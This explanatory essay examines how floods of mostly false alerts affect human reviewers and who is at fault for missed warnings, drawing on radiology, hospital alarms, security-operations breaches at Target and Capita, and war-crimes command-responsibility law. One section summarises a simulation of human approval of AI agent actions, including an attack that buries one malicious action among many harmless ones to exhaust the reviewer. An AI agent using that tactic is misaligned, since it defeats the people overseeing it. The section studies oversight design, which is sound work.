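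An undo button would be a simple remedy, but Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, report that later attempts to reproduce the result supporting it failed, including one of their own. Mitroff also later published evidence that people miss rare targets more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes that work, in which players of a game looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

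Slips of the finger are unlikely to explain errors by radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, or by someone who reads a transcript for ten minutes.

A more serious doubt is that laboratory studies may overstate the effect on reviewers. Caruso and colleagues found that people's criterion shifted more when experimenters told them after every trial whether they had been right, and few reviewers get such prompt feedback. The researchers also found signs of publication bias, and they could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

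Without feedback, people can even drift in the opposite direction. In some tasks where people sort ambiguous items, they start to count more borderline cases as part of a category when clear cases become rare. A reviewer who decides whether a violent passage is a threat or fiction does a similar task. If she never learns how her decisions turned out, she might begin to escalate harmless stories, which would produce more false alarms rather than more misses. Almost all of the research concerns images, though, so it is still uncertain how strongly either tendency affects people who read transcripts of long conversations.

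### Alarms on hospital wards

Hospitals offer evidence from people who work with false alarms every day, and the precision of their alarms can be very low. *Nurses' reactions to alarms in a neonatal intensive care unit* (Bitan, Meyer and colleagues, 2004) cites older counts from 1986 and 1997. In one intensive care unit, eight of 1,455 alarms, or about 0.5%, indicated real danger to the patient. In a children's unit, 86% of alarms were false and 8% were genuine clinical alarms. The counts differ partly because it is hard to judge whether an alarm was clinically significant. For example, a brief, true drop in oxygen that corrects itself could count either way.

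According to PSNet, a 2014 study found that the monitors on 66 adult intensive care beds raised more than two million alerts in a month. PSNet converts this to 187 alerts per patient per day, but two million a month is about 1,000 per bed per day. The lower figure probably covers only audible alarms, and even that is about one every eight minutes for each patient.

Bitan and colleagues recorded how nurses responded to monitor alarms in an Israeli unit for newborn babies. Over nearly 31 hours of observation, each monitor raised an average of 16.7 alarms an hour. A nurse looking after three babies would have faced about 50 alarms an hour, or one every 72 seconds, and at least one of her monitors would have been sounding 19% of the time. The researchers conclude that a nurse who responded to every alarm could hardly have done anything else that took more than a few seconds.

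Nurses treated the baby within a minute after about 10% of alarms, which is roughly what one would expect by chance, because they treated each baby about six times an hour anyway. After an alarm that lasted more than five seconds, though, treatment became about twice as likely, or more, depending on the type of alarm. More than half of all alarms stopped within five seconds. The nurses seem to have let the brief alarms pass and fitted the more persistent ones into their rounds.

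This looks more like skilled triage than fatigue. The study also counted a response only if a nurse approached the baby and did something to the baby or the equipment. A nurse who saw from across the room that a sensor had slipped, and correctly carried on, would not have counted. An unanswered alarm is therefore weak evidence of inattention by itself. But the study did not record whether babies came to harm, so it can't show that the nurses' sorting was safe.

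The evidence on drug warnings is less reassuring. They appear when a doctor orders a medicine that may interact with another or when the dose looks wrong. PSNet reports that clinicians override the vast majority of them, including "critical" ones, and that alert fatigue grows as people see more alerts. Most of the warnings are clinically unimportant and clinicians should override those, so a high override rate does not by itself prove fatigue, but the worry is that they do so out of habit.

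PSNet describes a case in which a teenager in hospital received 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic, largely because colleagues had advised the doctor who ordered it to "just ignore the alerts". Ignoring alerts was a working rule that staff passed on to each other, rather than one tired person's lapse. Prosecutors may still pursue an individual after a drug error, as they did with the American nurse RaDonda Vaught.

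The total harm is hard to estimate. In 2011 the *Boston Globe* linked more than 200 deaths over five years to failures to respond properly to alarms from patient monitors. PSNet notes that few studies measure the harm from alert fatigue, and it isn't possible to tell from a count of deaths how many would have been prevented by better alarms.

Hospitals have tried to reduce the number of alerts by removing trivial ones, adjusting alerts to the patient, and interrupting clinicians only for severe risks. For example, a warning about a drug that can damage the kidneys might appear only for patients whose test results put them at high risk. In primary care clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where clinicians received more than 100 alerts a day, a programme based on these principles reduced that number by a small but meaningful amount. PSNet contrasts this with aviation, where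 designers keep minor alerts out of the cockpit so that pilots can concentrate on serious ones.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

If false alarms wear people down, sending them more items could make a system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this for AI agents that ask a person to approve risky actions, such as deleting files or releasing software. The paper did not study human reviewers.

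The model gives the reviewer a reliability, r, which is the chance that she stops a dangerous action when she sees one. It depends on the number of actions she has already reviewed (n) and on her capacity (C):

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

In the formula, the reviewer makes no mistakes until she reaches her capacity. Each further review then lowers her reliability by two percentage points, until it levels off at 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, she catches every dangerous action at first but only one in five after 65 reviews. She never recovers, because the formula doesn't include rest.

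Turan applied the model to 125 actions that he had labelled himself. An AI model and a set of fixed rules scored each action for risk. The system escalated actions that scored above a threshold to the simulated reviewer and allowed the rest automatically. The table shows what share of dangerous actions got through, either because the system allowed them or because the reviewer approved them.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if all are escalated |
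|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse at every capacity. Turan stresses that this result follows from assuming that the reviewer tires, and that researchers would have to measure the fatigue curve in real people to make it an empirical finding. The figures are pessimistic because the scoring system was weak on a deliberately difficult set of actions, but also optimistic because a real reviewer would make mistakes even when fresh.

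The result also depends on the order in which the reviewer sees the escalations. In this model, even an exhausted reviewer catches 20% of the dangerous actions she sees, which is better than letting them all through. An extra escalation does harm only if it uses up attention she would have given to a later one. Sorting the queue by score would therefore remove the problem here too, and a team that reads yesterday's flags can do that. The danger of too many requests is more realistic for someone who approves an agent's actions as they happen, because she can't sort them first.

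Dangerous actions also made up two thirds of Turan's set, whereas most monitors look for rare problems. His simulated attack is closer to those conditions, because the attacker hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones to tire the reviewer. When the system escalated 88% of harmless actions, the attack had a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions. When it escalated 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker had sent about 100. With enough harmless actions, the success rate reached about 80% at both escalation rates.

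There is some evidence that people who supervise agents tire of approving requests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, draw on reports of "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. They argue that companies leave oversight almost entirely to users but give them few of the tools they need to do it well. Their recommendations include rotating people through the work and training them to recognise signs of fatigue. This is a position paper, and it doesn't test whether these measures would lead people to approve fewer dangerous actions.

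### How much depends on the individual

A manager who knows a monitor's precision and the team's workload can predict much of how the team will behave. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, participants using the same alarm system attended to nearly all alarms or widely ignored them, depending on how common faults were, whether they could check the alarms, and how much else they had to do. Participants controlled none of these conditions, but an overseer usually controls at least whether people can check alarms and how much other work they have.

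Telling people to try harder has limits. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, one of the researchers behind the mammogram study suggests that something like half of missed cancers might be due to their rarity, not to a bad image or a careless radiologist, and says people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over this. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them, but rarity had a stronger influence than reward. Peltier and Becker describe seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect of rarity, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to slow down. Only one, which mixed in short bursts of common targets with feedback, increased detection, and it also increased false alarms.

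People still differ a great deal in how well they find rare targets. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students on a search for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T present in 10% of the displays. Five measures, including visual memory and the ability to sustain attention, together explained more than half of the variation in accuracy. The strongest predictor was how well the same people searched when targets were common, which alone would account for about 45%. People who found more of the rare targets also tended to search longer before giving up. In an earlier study of 40 people that Peltier and Becker cite, three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them.

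These differences don't by themselves show who is to blame. A limited visual memory is not a fault, and an employer who assigns people to this work could test for it. Reviewers have more choice about how long they search, but less so if they must close a certain number of flags an hour. The case for blaming reviewers is stronger when they have time to read flags but close them unopened, because neither the rarity of real problems nor the workload explains that.

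A single miss is poor evidence of whether a reviewer was careful. Suppose a careful reviewer misses 30% of real cases, like the radiologists in the clinic. If she reviews ten real flags over a year, she has about a 97% chance of missing at least one. An investigator who starts from the harm will find that miss and may take it for negligence, although nearly every equally careful colleague would have one too.

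Evans and colleagues' method of slipping known cases into ordinary work could make the comparison fairer if it became a routine audit. A company could mix transcripts of known violations into the review queue and compare how many each reviewer catches. If everyone misses about 30%, the cause is probably the queue, but if one person misses 80%, it is more likely to be that person or the conditions of their shift. The manager could also use the audit to estimate how many real flags the team was likely to be missing, and would then have reason to expect more misses.

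## Missed alerts in security operations

Many large organisations have a security operations centre, or SOC, a team that watches their computers and networks for attacks. Its analysts review floods of mostly harmless alerts, and their tools record when each alert arrived and when somebody responded. After a breach, investigators can often tell from these records whether one person made a mistake or the whole team was falling behind.

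### From detection rule to closure

An alert begins with a detection rule, which describes activity that may be part of an attack, such as one machine trying to contact hundreds of others within seconds. When software finds matching activity, it sends an alert to a central system that collects alerts from many tools and gives each one a priority, typically from P1 (critical) to P5 (minor). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains in its *Penalty Notice* (2025) against the outsourcing company Capita that there is no common standard for these ratings, and each organisation sets them according to its own systems and the risks it is willing to take.

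A junior analyst then triages the alert. She checks logs from around that time, often following a written procedure called a playbook or runbook, and decides whether the activity was harmless. If so, she closes the alert. Otherwise she escalates it to a more experienced analyst, who investigates further and may quarantine the machine by cutting it off from the network. Some SOCs also block certain kinds of attack automatically, without an analyst reading the alert.

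The amount of this work depends heavily on how the rules are written. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper on designing better rules, cites research suggesting that unspecific rules give analysts a tremendous amount of unnecessary work. SOCs can add machine-learning tools that sort, rank or group the alerts, but critics call these "end of pipe" solutions because they only deal with alerts the rules have already produced. An unspecific rule has much the same effect as a low threshold, and someone chose it before any analyst saw an alert.

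### What one SOC's alerts turned out to be

Companies rarely let outsiders study their alerts. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million alerts that the security operations centre of a University of Illinois supercomputing facility recorded between 2018 and 2022. From December 2020 the network produced about 25,000 alerts a day. An automatic system dealt with 45% of them, leaving nearly 13,800 a day for a team of nine. If all nine had spent an eight-hour day on nothing else, they would have had about 19 seconds for each alert.

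The researchers sorted the alerts from this later period by cause:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Harmless activity that correctly matched a rule | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

The precision of these alerts depends on what counts as a real problem. It is 0.01% if only successful attacks count, and about 27% if all known attacks count, including failed ones. But at least 76% of the alerts correctly reported the kind of event that the rule described. Saying that 99.99% of a SOC's alerts are false could therefore be misleading even if the arithmetic is right.

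The 0.01% is also a poor measure of how many attacks there were. One attack in November 2021 set off 1,101 alerts, which would be nearly all of the 1,114 in the top row. The attacker got into a server at 03:42 through a database account with no password, without setting off an alert. Two minutes later, the server began scanning outside machines for weaknesses, which raised the first alert. An analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off at 07:11, almost three and a half hours later.

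An analyst needed to open only one of those 1,101 alerts to start an investigation. The number was also a strong warning, since the average machine on the network raised 0.14 alerts in four hours. Yang and colleagues suggest that unusual patterns like this could help analysts pick out real attacks. An analyst who sees alerts grouped by machine would notice this server much sooner than one who reads them in the order they arrive.

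But grouping alerts can remove useful details. When an attacker scanned 200 machines, the monitoring tool recorded one alert that didn't identify the machines. The researchers could identify the target of only about half the alerts until they searched separate connection logs, which the SOC deletes after two years. An overseer who groups alerts to reduce their number could lose the details that would have shown an alert to be serious.

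About a month before the November attack, the same attacker scanned the network on five days and raised five alerts. At the time these were five among millions, because almost all of the failed attacks that the SOC blocked were scans, and they look like early warnings only in hindsight. No single alert seems to have given the team reason to know that this attacker would succeed.

Staffing may also have affected how quickly the SOC found attacks. It operates around the clock, with fewer people at night. More attacks began outside working hours than during them, but the SOC discovered most attacks during working hours, especially between 8 and 10 in the morning.

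These figures come from one research facility with an unusually open network, and they leave out alerts from software on individual machines. Reading every alert would not have revealed every attack, because four of the 11 successful attacks that the researchers could compare with the alerts were undetectable from the alerts alone.

### Benign triggers

Nearly half of the alerts in Illinois were what security researchers call benign triggers, in which a rule correctly detects activity that has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule might detect an outdated, vulnerable version of Java that the organisation keeps because an old program needs it. In a strict false alarm, by contrast, there is no real security event behind the alert.

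Analysts often call both of these false positives. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 SOC workers, who confirmed that their tools had high false positive rates. The researchers then interviewed 21 practitioners and found that most of the supposed false positives were benign triggers. This may help explain why SOC staff in an earlier set of 18 interviews, cited by Yang and colleagues, worried about the volume of alerts but, surprisingly, not about false positives.

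The distinction affects when an alert counts as notice. Suppose an alert reports that an administrator logged in from abroad at 3 a.m. The analyst has learned nothing about the administrator if the software misread the location, but if the login happened as reported, she has a fact that needs context, and a colleague may know whether the administrator is travelling. The test of reason to know starts from facts that a person actually had, so a benign trigger can justify a duty to inquire even if most such logins turn out to be harmless, particularly when one phone call would settle the matter.

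A record of harmless alerts can weaken that duty, but only for alerts with the same explanation. If a backup program sets off a rule every night at 2 a.m., an analyst can reasonably expect tonight's 2 a.m. alert to be the backup too. The backup doesn't explain an alert from the same rule at noon on a machine that has no backup program. A manager can tell these alerts apart if they recorded why each earlier alert was harmless, but not if they know only that the rule is "99% false".

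The explanation can also stop being true. The old version of Java may be an acceptable risk while nobody outside the organisation can reach the machine, but a serious one after somebody connects the machine to the internet. The alerts that analysts closed in the meantime are evidence that the organisation knew about the weakness, so if an attacker later uses it, the organisation can hardly argue that it had received only false alarms.

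Analysts may not be good at explaining their decisions. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* describes a field study in which 12 employees of a SOC judged real alarms from their own workplace. They were right in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. The 83% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the alarms were false. The weak justifications are more worrying, because an analyst who closes an alert for the wrong reason may not notice when the right reason no longer applies, and an investigator who reads her notes may learn little about why she closed it.

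### Target's ignored warnings

In late 2013 criminals stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the US retailer Target, along with personal details of up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based on press coverage and expert analyses, reconstructs the attack. The attackers reportedly got in with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By 30 November they had infected most of Target's tills with malware that copied card data.

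That day they also installed malware to send the data out of the company, and a detection tool called FireEye raised urgent alerts. It raised more when they updated the malware on 2 and 3 December. Target's antivirus software had already detected malicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November. The stolen data began to leave the network on 2 December, about two days after the first FireEye alerts. Target says it learned of the breach only when the Justice Department contacted it on 12 December.

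According to the Star Tribune, which relied partly on a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, a security team in Bangalore received the alerts and notified the SOC in Minneapolis. Target said its staff had evaluated the activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow-up". If that is accurate, the mistake was different from the one in the invented company, where nobody had opened flag 312.

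The volume of alerts may have contributed to the mistake. A former employee told the Star Tribune that the security operations center received 10,000 to 50,000 alerts a day and had not fully integrated FireEye into its work. A consultant thought the team probably didn't trust the tool yet, because it was still being fine-tuned. In Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms*, a Target spokeswoman referred to the "vast number of technical events" that the company logged each week. The FireEye alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate Commerce Committee staff thought analysts could have mistaken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms frequently.

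But FireEye had marked these alerts as urgent and repeated them, and it had identified the outside servers to which the thieves planned to send the data. A different product had detected a problem on the same server. An analyst who knew all of this would have had much stronger grounds to investigate than any single alert provided. The published accounts don't establish whether any one person knew all of it.

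FireEye could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had turned that function off. Specialists told the Star Tribune that this was not uncommon, because security staff like to examine threats themselves. It can be a sensible choice, since with automatic deletion a false alarm can delete a harmless file. But with the function off, an alert gave the company no protection unless someone followed it up.

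### What the court made of the warnings

Banks that had issued the stolen cards sued Target for negligence. Target asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that it had no duty to protect the banks from other people's crimes. Judge Paul Magnuson of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the claim to proceed in *In re: Target Corporation Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2014). The banks had plausibly alleged that Target's own conduct created a foreseeable risk, so they did not need to show that it had a special duty to control the hackers.

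Magnuson considered how foreseeable the harm was, how closely it was connected to Target's conduct, whether the conduct was morally blameworthy, whether liability would help prevent future harm, and how burdensome the duty would be. He held that the banks had plausibly alleged that Target caused foreseeable harm by switching off some of its defences and ignoring warnings early in the attack. He found the disabled feature enough by itself to support a direct negligence claim, but did not say the same of the ignored warnings.

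At this stage of a lawsuit, the judge has to assume that the facts the plaintiffs allege are true. In analyzing negligence, Magnuson did not consider how many alerts Target received, how many were false, or what a careful analyst would have made of "malware.binary". Those questions would have mattered at a trial, but the case never went to trial. Courthouse News reports that Target agreed to pay the banks $39 million. The ruling supports the view that ignored alerts can form part of a negligence claim, but no court decided whether Target was at fault for missing them, or whether any fault lay in one bad judgment or in the way the SOC worked.

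### Capita's 58-hour delay

The Capita case produced a finding of fault and much better evidence about how the company handled alerts. Capita administers pensions and provides other services for companies and public bodies. In March 2023 an employee's device downloaded a malicious file, probably from a compromised website. The table follows the timeline in the ICO decision.

| Date and time | Event | Time since the alert |
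|---|---|---|
| 22 March, 07:52 | The device downloads the malicious file | 8 minutes before |
| 22 March, 08:00 | Capita's detection tool raises a P2 ("high") alert | 0 |
| 22 March, 12:21 | The attacker logs in with an administrator's account | 4 hours 21 minutes |
| 23 March, 13:06 | The tool detects malware stealing passwords from browsers | 29 hours 6 minutes |
| 24 March, 18:07 | The SOC quarantines the device | 58 hours 7 minutes |
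| 29 March, 17:26 | The attacker begins to copy data out of the network | Over 7 days |
| 31 March, 00:22 | The attacker begins to deploy ransomware, which locks up data | Over 8 days |

By the time the SOC quarantined the device, the attacker had moved to other parts of the network and went on to take data about more than 6.6 million people.

The alert was clear. It contained phrases such as "Credential Access" and "Privilege Escalation", identified the device's network address and referred the analyst to a particular runbook. The ICO thought it should have become a P1 alert once the tool detected two well-known kinds of malware. Even for P2 alerts, Capita aimed to respond to 95% within one hour, but it exceeded that time by more than 57 hours for this one.

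From November 2022 to March 2023, Capita responded to only 19% to 29% of its P2 alerts within the one-hour deadline. It also missed its targets for every other priority level throughout the six months before the attack and the six months after it. These figures are better evidence that the SOC was failing than a single late response, because a team that exactly meets a 95% target still responds late to one alert in 20. But the monthly percentages don't show whether a delay as long as 58 hours was unusual.

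Capita often had only one analyst per shift. The ICO considered three typical for an organisation of Capita's size, and cited studies by the professional bodies SANS and ISACA that suggest three to five for a SOC handling about 200 alerts a day. (By that ratio the Illinois SOC would need over 200 analysts per shift, so their alert figure must cover only a small part of what a network tool records.) If shifts lasted eight hours, about seven passed before anyone quarantined the device, so it is difficult to attribute the delay to one inattentive person.

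### Capita's defence and the finding of fault

Capita argued that its SOC was handling far more alerts than usual. In the first three weeks of March, total alerts were 22% above average for the period the ICO examined, and P2 alerts were 100% above average. The ICO did not accept this argument, because Capita had met its P2 target even less often in December and January, when it received fewer alerts. The analyst also had no P1 alerts to handle at the time. A surge in alerts might excuse a delay by a team that normally keeps up, but this team had been falling behind for months.

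Capita also said that its software had stopped the malicious process automatically. The ICO found this inconsistent with the company's earlier answers and thought it made little difference, since the process had run long enough to download more malware. As with Target, the automatic defences left a task for staff. A person still had to isolate the device, and Capita needed enough staff to do this.

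In October 2025 the ICO fined two Capita companies a total of £14 million, down from the £45 million it had first proposed. The companies admitted the infringements as part of a settlement. The fine was not for the missed alert alone, because it also covered a failure, going back to 2018, to stop intruders from moving through the network and gaining more powerful accounts.

The ICO mainly faulted how Capita handled alerts. It dated that infringement from 1 September 2022, more than six months before the malicious file arrived, because Capita was already missing its targets by then. On this view, Capita would have been in breach even without an attack. The single alert mattered because it linked the breach to the harm. The ICO concluded that a response within one hour, or even within four, would probably have contained the attack.

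The regulator called the infringements negligent, not intentional. Senior managers knew about the SOC's poor performance, and staff had made a case for more investment in September 2022, which the company approved in January 2023. Capita could fairly say that it was already trying to fix the problem. But the regulator added that managers ought to have known about it anyway, given how consistently the SOC missed its targets, so not asking would not have helped them. It also judged that Capita could have afforded more analysts sooner, since it more than doubled their number after the attack. This is weaker evidence, because after a disaster a company may spend money that would have seemed excessive before.

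The difference between the two cases partly reflects the law. UK data protection law requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures", which gives a regulator reason to look at staffing and procedures. The banks suing Target had to link particular conduct to their losses, so it made sense for them to emphasise specific warnings and a feature that somebody had switched off.

Neither decision depended on calculating how many earlier alerts had been real. In Capita's case, the company's own rules partly took the place of such a calculation. Its P2 rating meant that the alert should receive a response within an hour, regardless of how earlier alerts had turned out. Capita objected that its targets were internal and deliberately ambitious, and that the ICO should not be enforcing them. The ICO replied that it had to consider a company's internal measures to judge whether its security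 was adequate.

Capita's objection raises a real concern, because companies may set looser targets if regulators can use ambitious ones against them. The ICO partly avoided this problem by comparing Capita with 16 other security services, whose targets for similar alerts ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged just over one hour. *UK ICO Issues a £14 Million Fine for Poor Data Security*, a commentary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, concludes that companies need the staff, procedures and automation to meet the targets they set. A company with a two-day target for high-priority alerts might have met it more often here, but would have had to explain why its competitors promised to respond within hours.

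## When warnings give a commander reason to know

Military headquarters can also receive more reports than a commander has time to read, and courts have had to decide which reports gave the commander reason to know of a crime. Under the law of command responsibility, a superior can be criminally responsible for failing to deal with crimes by subordinates, even if the superior neither ordered nor wanted them. The most detailed case law comes from two courts that the United Nations set up in the 1990s, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) and its counterpart for Rwanda. Their statutes define this responsibility in identical terms.

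The prosecution has to prove three things, according to the judgment against the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, quoted by the Case Matrix Network, an online guide to international criminal law. First, the accused was the superior of the person who committed the crime. Second, the accused knew or had reason to know that the subordinate was about to commit it or had done so. Third, the accused failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish the subordinate.

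In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Enver Hadžihasanović and Amir Kubura* (2008), the appeal judges required a superior to have "effective control", meaning the practical ability to prevent or punish the crime. A formal position is a good reason to assume that an officer had this control, but the prosecution still has to prove it beyond reasonable doubt if the officer disputes it.

Knowing about crimes may not be enough to convict someone who had no power over the people committing them. *The Hostages Trial*, a post-war case that the International Committee of the Red Cross publishes for teaching, includes the acquittal of Foertsch, a German chief of staff. The American judges had no doubt that he knew of unlawful acts, but he had no authority to command troops in the field, and they found no evidence that he had taken part. A reviewer who can escalate a flag but can't act on it is in a similar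 position.

A hypothetical army prison camp shows how the test applies to a flood of flags. A monitor scans the guards' messages and duty logs for signs that they are mistreating prisoners. In one month it raises 10,000 flags, of which 100 are real, a precision of 1%. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take 1,667 hours, a month's work for about ten people. The camp commander's staff read 500, chosen at random, and find five real cases. They put these figures in a one-page summary for her. One of the 9,500 unread flags is on a guard's message about making a certain prisoner "talk". The guard tortures the man three days after sending it. The guards are the commander's subordinates, so the tribunals' test applies to her without analogy.

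### Information the commander never read

In 2001 the ICTY's Appeals Chamber decided the Čelebići case, about a prison camp in Bosnia. It held that information available to a superior can give him reason to know, even if he never acquainted himself with it. The information can be written or spoken, and it doesn't have to come from a formal monitoring system. The IRMCT, which took over the tribunals' remaining work, collects this passage and other leading ones in *Had reason to know standard*. The Čelebići standard is broader than the one in the article for insurance staff discussed earlier, which starts from facts that a person actually knew.

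Read literally, the Čelebići rule covers the guard's message, because it was on the commander's own system and she could have opened it. A trial chamber took a narrower view in the Naser Orić case. According to the Case Matrix Network, the chamber required the superior's "factual awareness" of information that should have led him to find out more. The judges feared that without this requirement the rule would come close to strict liability, which is guilt without fault.

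Čelebići carries more weight because appeal judges decided it, and a later trial chamber repeated that the accused need not have read the information. But the Čelebići judges also said that courts must consider the superior's specific situation at the time. A commander with one unopened letter on her desk is in a very different situation from one with 9,500 unread flags on a server. The second commander could open any flag, but she couldn't read them all, and she had no indication of which one mattered.

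The monthly summary is a much easier case. If she read it, she had the awareness that the Orić judges required, and even if she left it unread, it was available to her, which is enough under Čelebići.

### General information about the right kind of crime

A warning doesn't have to name a victim or a date. The Čelebići judges gave the example of a commander who hears that some soldiers are violent or unstable, or were drinking before a mission. A warning also doesn't need the right label. In a Rwandan case about the radio station RTLM, whose journalists incited crimes against Tutsi, the Appeals Chamber found it irrelevant that the Ministry of Information had not described the broadcasts as criminal at the time. By the same reasoning, the vague name "malware.binary" on FireEye's alert at Target would not settle whether that alert gave notice.

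The information must still point to the right kind of crime. Milorad Krnojelac ran a prison where guards beat and tortured detainees. A beating is torture only if the guard inflicts it for a prohibited purpose, such as punishing an escape attempt. The Appeals Chamber therefore held that Krnojelac had reason to know of torture only if he had information, even if only general, that alerted him to the risk of beatings for such a purpose, and not just to the risk of beatings. Similarly, in genocide cases the superior must have known or had reason to know of the subordinate's genocidal intent, though judges usually infer this from the circumstances.

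How a monitor sorts its flags can therefore affect what they warn a commander about. If the camp's monitor puts insults, shoving and beatings into one category called "hostile conduct", thousands of flags might warn the commander that her guards are harsh without warning her of torture. Flags in a category for violence during questioning could warn her of torture even if none of them named a prisoner.

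The guard's message is more specific than the law requires, since it identifies the guard, the prisoner and the purpose. But it is a weak warning because 99 out of 100 flags are false. The judges in these cases mostly decided how vague a warning can be, so we can't infer from their rulings how unreliable one can be.

### How alarming the information must be

The tribunals also require information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry". They based this requirement on a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which covers superiors who had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a subordinate was breaking the law or was going to. According to the ICTY judgment in Hadžihasanović's case, a superior who has alarming information but neither draws that conclusion nor looks further counts as knowing of the crime.

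A commander can have reason to know of a risk even if the crime is not substantially likely. General Pavle Strugar's forces had unlawfully shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik, and he had reason to know that they might do it again when they attacked a nearby position. The trial judges called this risk a "clear possibility" and "not slight or remote", but held that it was not enough before the attack because the evidence did not show that unlawful shelling was substantially likely. The Appeals Chamber ruled in 2008 that this was an error of law. It was enough that Strugar had information that put him on notice of the risk and was alarming enough to justify further inquiry. The trial judges had also doubted that more investigation before the attack would have helped him, but that doubt did not change the result.

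This ruling supports the argument that unreliable flags can give a commander reason to know, since a superior may have to inquire into something that probably won't happen. But a risk that is "not slight or remote" is presumably higher than 1%, and Strugar's forces had done the same thing before. The judgments don't give a minimum probability.

The Case Matrix Network quotes the Appeals Chamber in Krnojelac's case, which said the trial judges should have asked whether the detainees' reports to him were alarming enough to require him to investigate, not whether they were true. A flag that turns out to be false may therefore still have been worth checking. Equally, the guard's message does not become alarming because the guard later tortured the prisoner.

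The answer also depends on whether a court considers one flag or all of them. Each unread flag has about a 1% chance of being real, but the commander should expect about 95 real cases among all 9,500. Allowing for chance in a sample of 500, the number is probably between 30 and 220. The Hadžihasanović judges approved of assessing whether the information "taken as a whole" was sufficiently alarming. Dozens of probable cases of mistreatment in one camp would very likely meet that test.

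Confirming only that mistreatment is continuing would take fairly little time. Reading another 300 flags at random would take 50 hours and have about a 95% chance of turning up at least one more real case, but only about a 3% chance of turning up the guard's message. The commander could easily have learned that her camp had a problem without knowing which prisoner was in danger.

### Past offences and a bad situation

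Knowledge of earlier crimes can make a warning more alarming. The ICTY's trial judges found that Amir Kubura, a Bosnian army officer, had failed to punish troops who plundered villages in June 1993, and that his troops plundered again that November. The trial judgment could be read to mean that any failure to punish known crimes automatically proves a superior had reason to know of later ones, which the Appeals Chamber warned would be an error of law. Whether past offences are alarming enough to justify further inquiry depends on the circumstances.

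The appeal judges thought the failure to punish relevant because subordinates are likely to take it as acceptance or even encouragement, which makes new crimes more likely. The Lieber Institute's *"Reason to Know" in the Law of Command Responsibility* criticises the usual sharp division between a commander who endorses a crime and one who merely neglects to supervise, because it oversimplifies how people communicate and how military organisations work. A commander who reads about five confirmed cases and does nothing may well be communicating acceptance to the guards.

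Those five cases weaken the excuse that the monitor was unreliable. The commander knows that about 1% of the flags are real because her staff confirmed some of them, and each confirmed case was an offence by her own guards. The same figure would mean much less if it came from tests on artificial messages or from someone else's camp.

The five cases are a better guide to the next one when they have more in common. To decide whether a superior actually knew of crimes, the tribunals consider factors such as the number and type of crimes, where and when they happened, who was involved and whether the method was similar. One trial chamber thought judges could also use these factors to decide whether a superior had reason to know. If all five confirmed cases came from the night shift in one block, and the guard who sent the message worked that shift, his message would stand out from the other unread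 flags. There would be much less reason to read it first if the cases came from different places and had little in common.

Krnojelac's case shows how such details can add up. He saw a guard beat a detainee after a failed escape. The trial judges thought this did not give him reason to know of other torture, but the appeal judges disagreed. He also knew that the prison held people because they were Muslim and that the guards were mistreating them, and interrogations were frequent. In that context, the beating was alarming enough to require an investigation.

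General knowledge of a bad situation is not enough to give a commander reason to know of his subordinates' crimes. In the case of Ignace Bagilishema, a local mayor in Rwanda, the Appeals Chamber distinguished between information about the general situation in the country and information that his own subordinates might commit crimes. Augustin Bizimungu, a senior Rwandan army officer, later argued that he had known only of the general situation. He had received reports of "disturbances" in the town of Butare, but he said they did not implicate soldiers. The trial judges had also relied on the reports he received from every army unit and on the organised nature of the crimes. The Appeals Chamber rejected his argument that the judges had used the wrong standard.

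The total of 10,000 flags alone is closer to general information because it depends heavily on the monitor's threshold. A sudden rise at one block with no change in the threshold would be much more informative.

The distinction isn't always sharp, though. Another trial chamber thought a superior who knows male guards are likely to commit sexual violence against women in detention has enough notice to take extra precautions. Such knowledge is close to general, although it concerns a particular group in the superior's custody. The same judges said an absence of information can also suggest a need to inquire. If the guards in one block stopped writing their logs, the monitor would raise fewer flags there, and the commander might have good reason to ask why.

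### Whether a commander must look for information

In Čelebići, the prosecution argued that a superior also has reason to know of crimes if he lacks information because he seriously neglected his duty to obtain it. The Appeals Chamber rejected this argument. It said that failing to stay informed, or to set up a monitoring system, might lead to military discipline but would not necessarily be a crime. The exception is a superior who has the means to find out and deliberately refrains from doing so.

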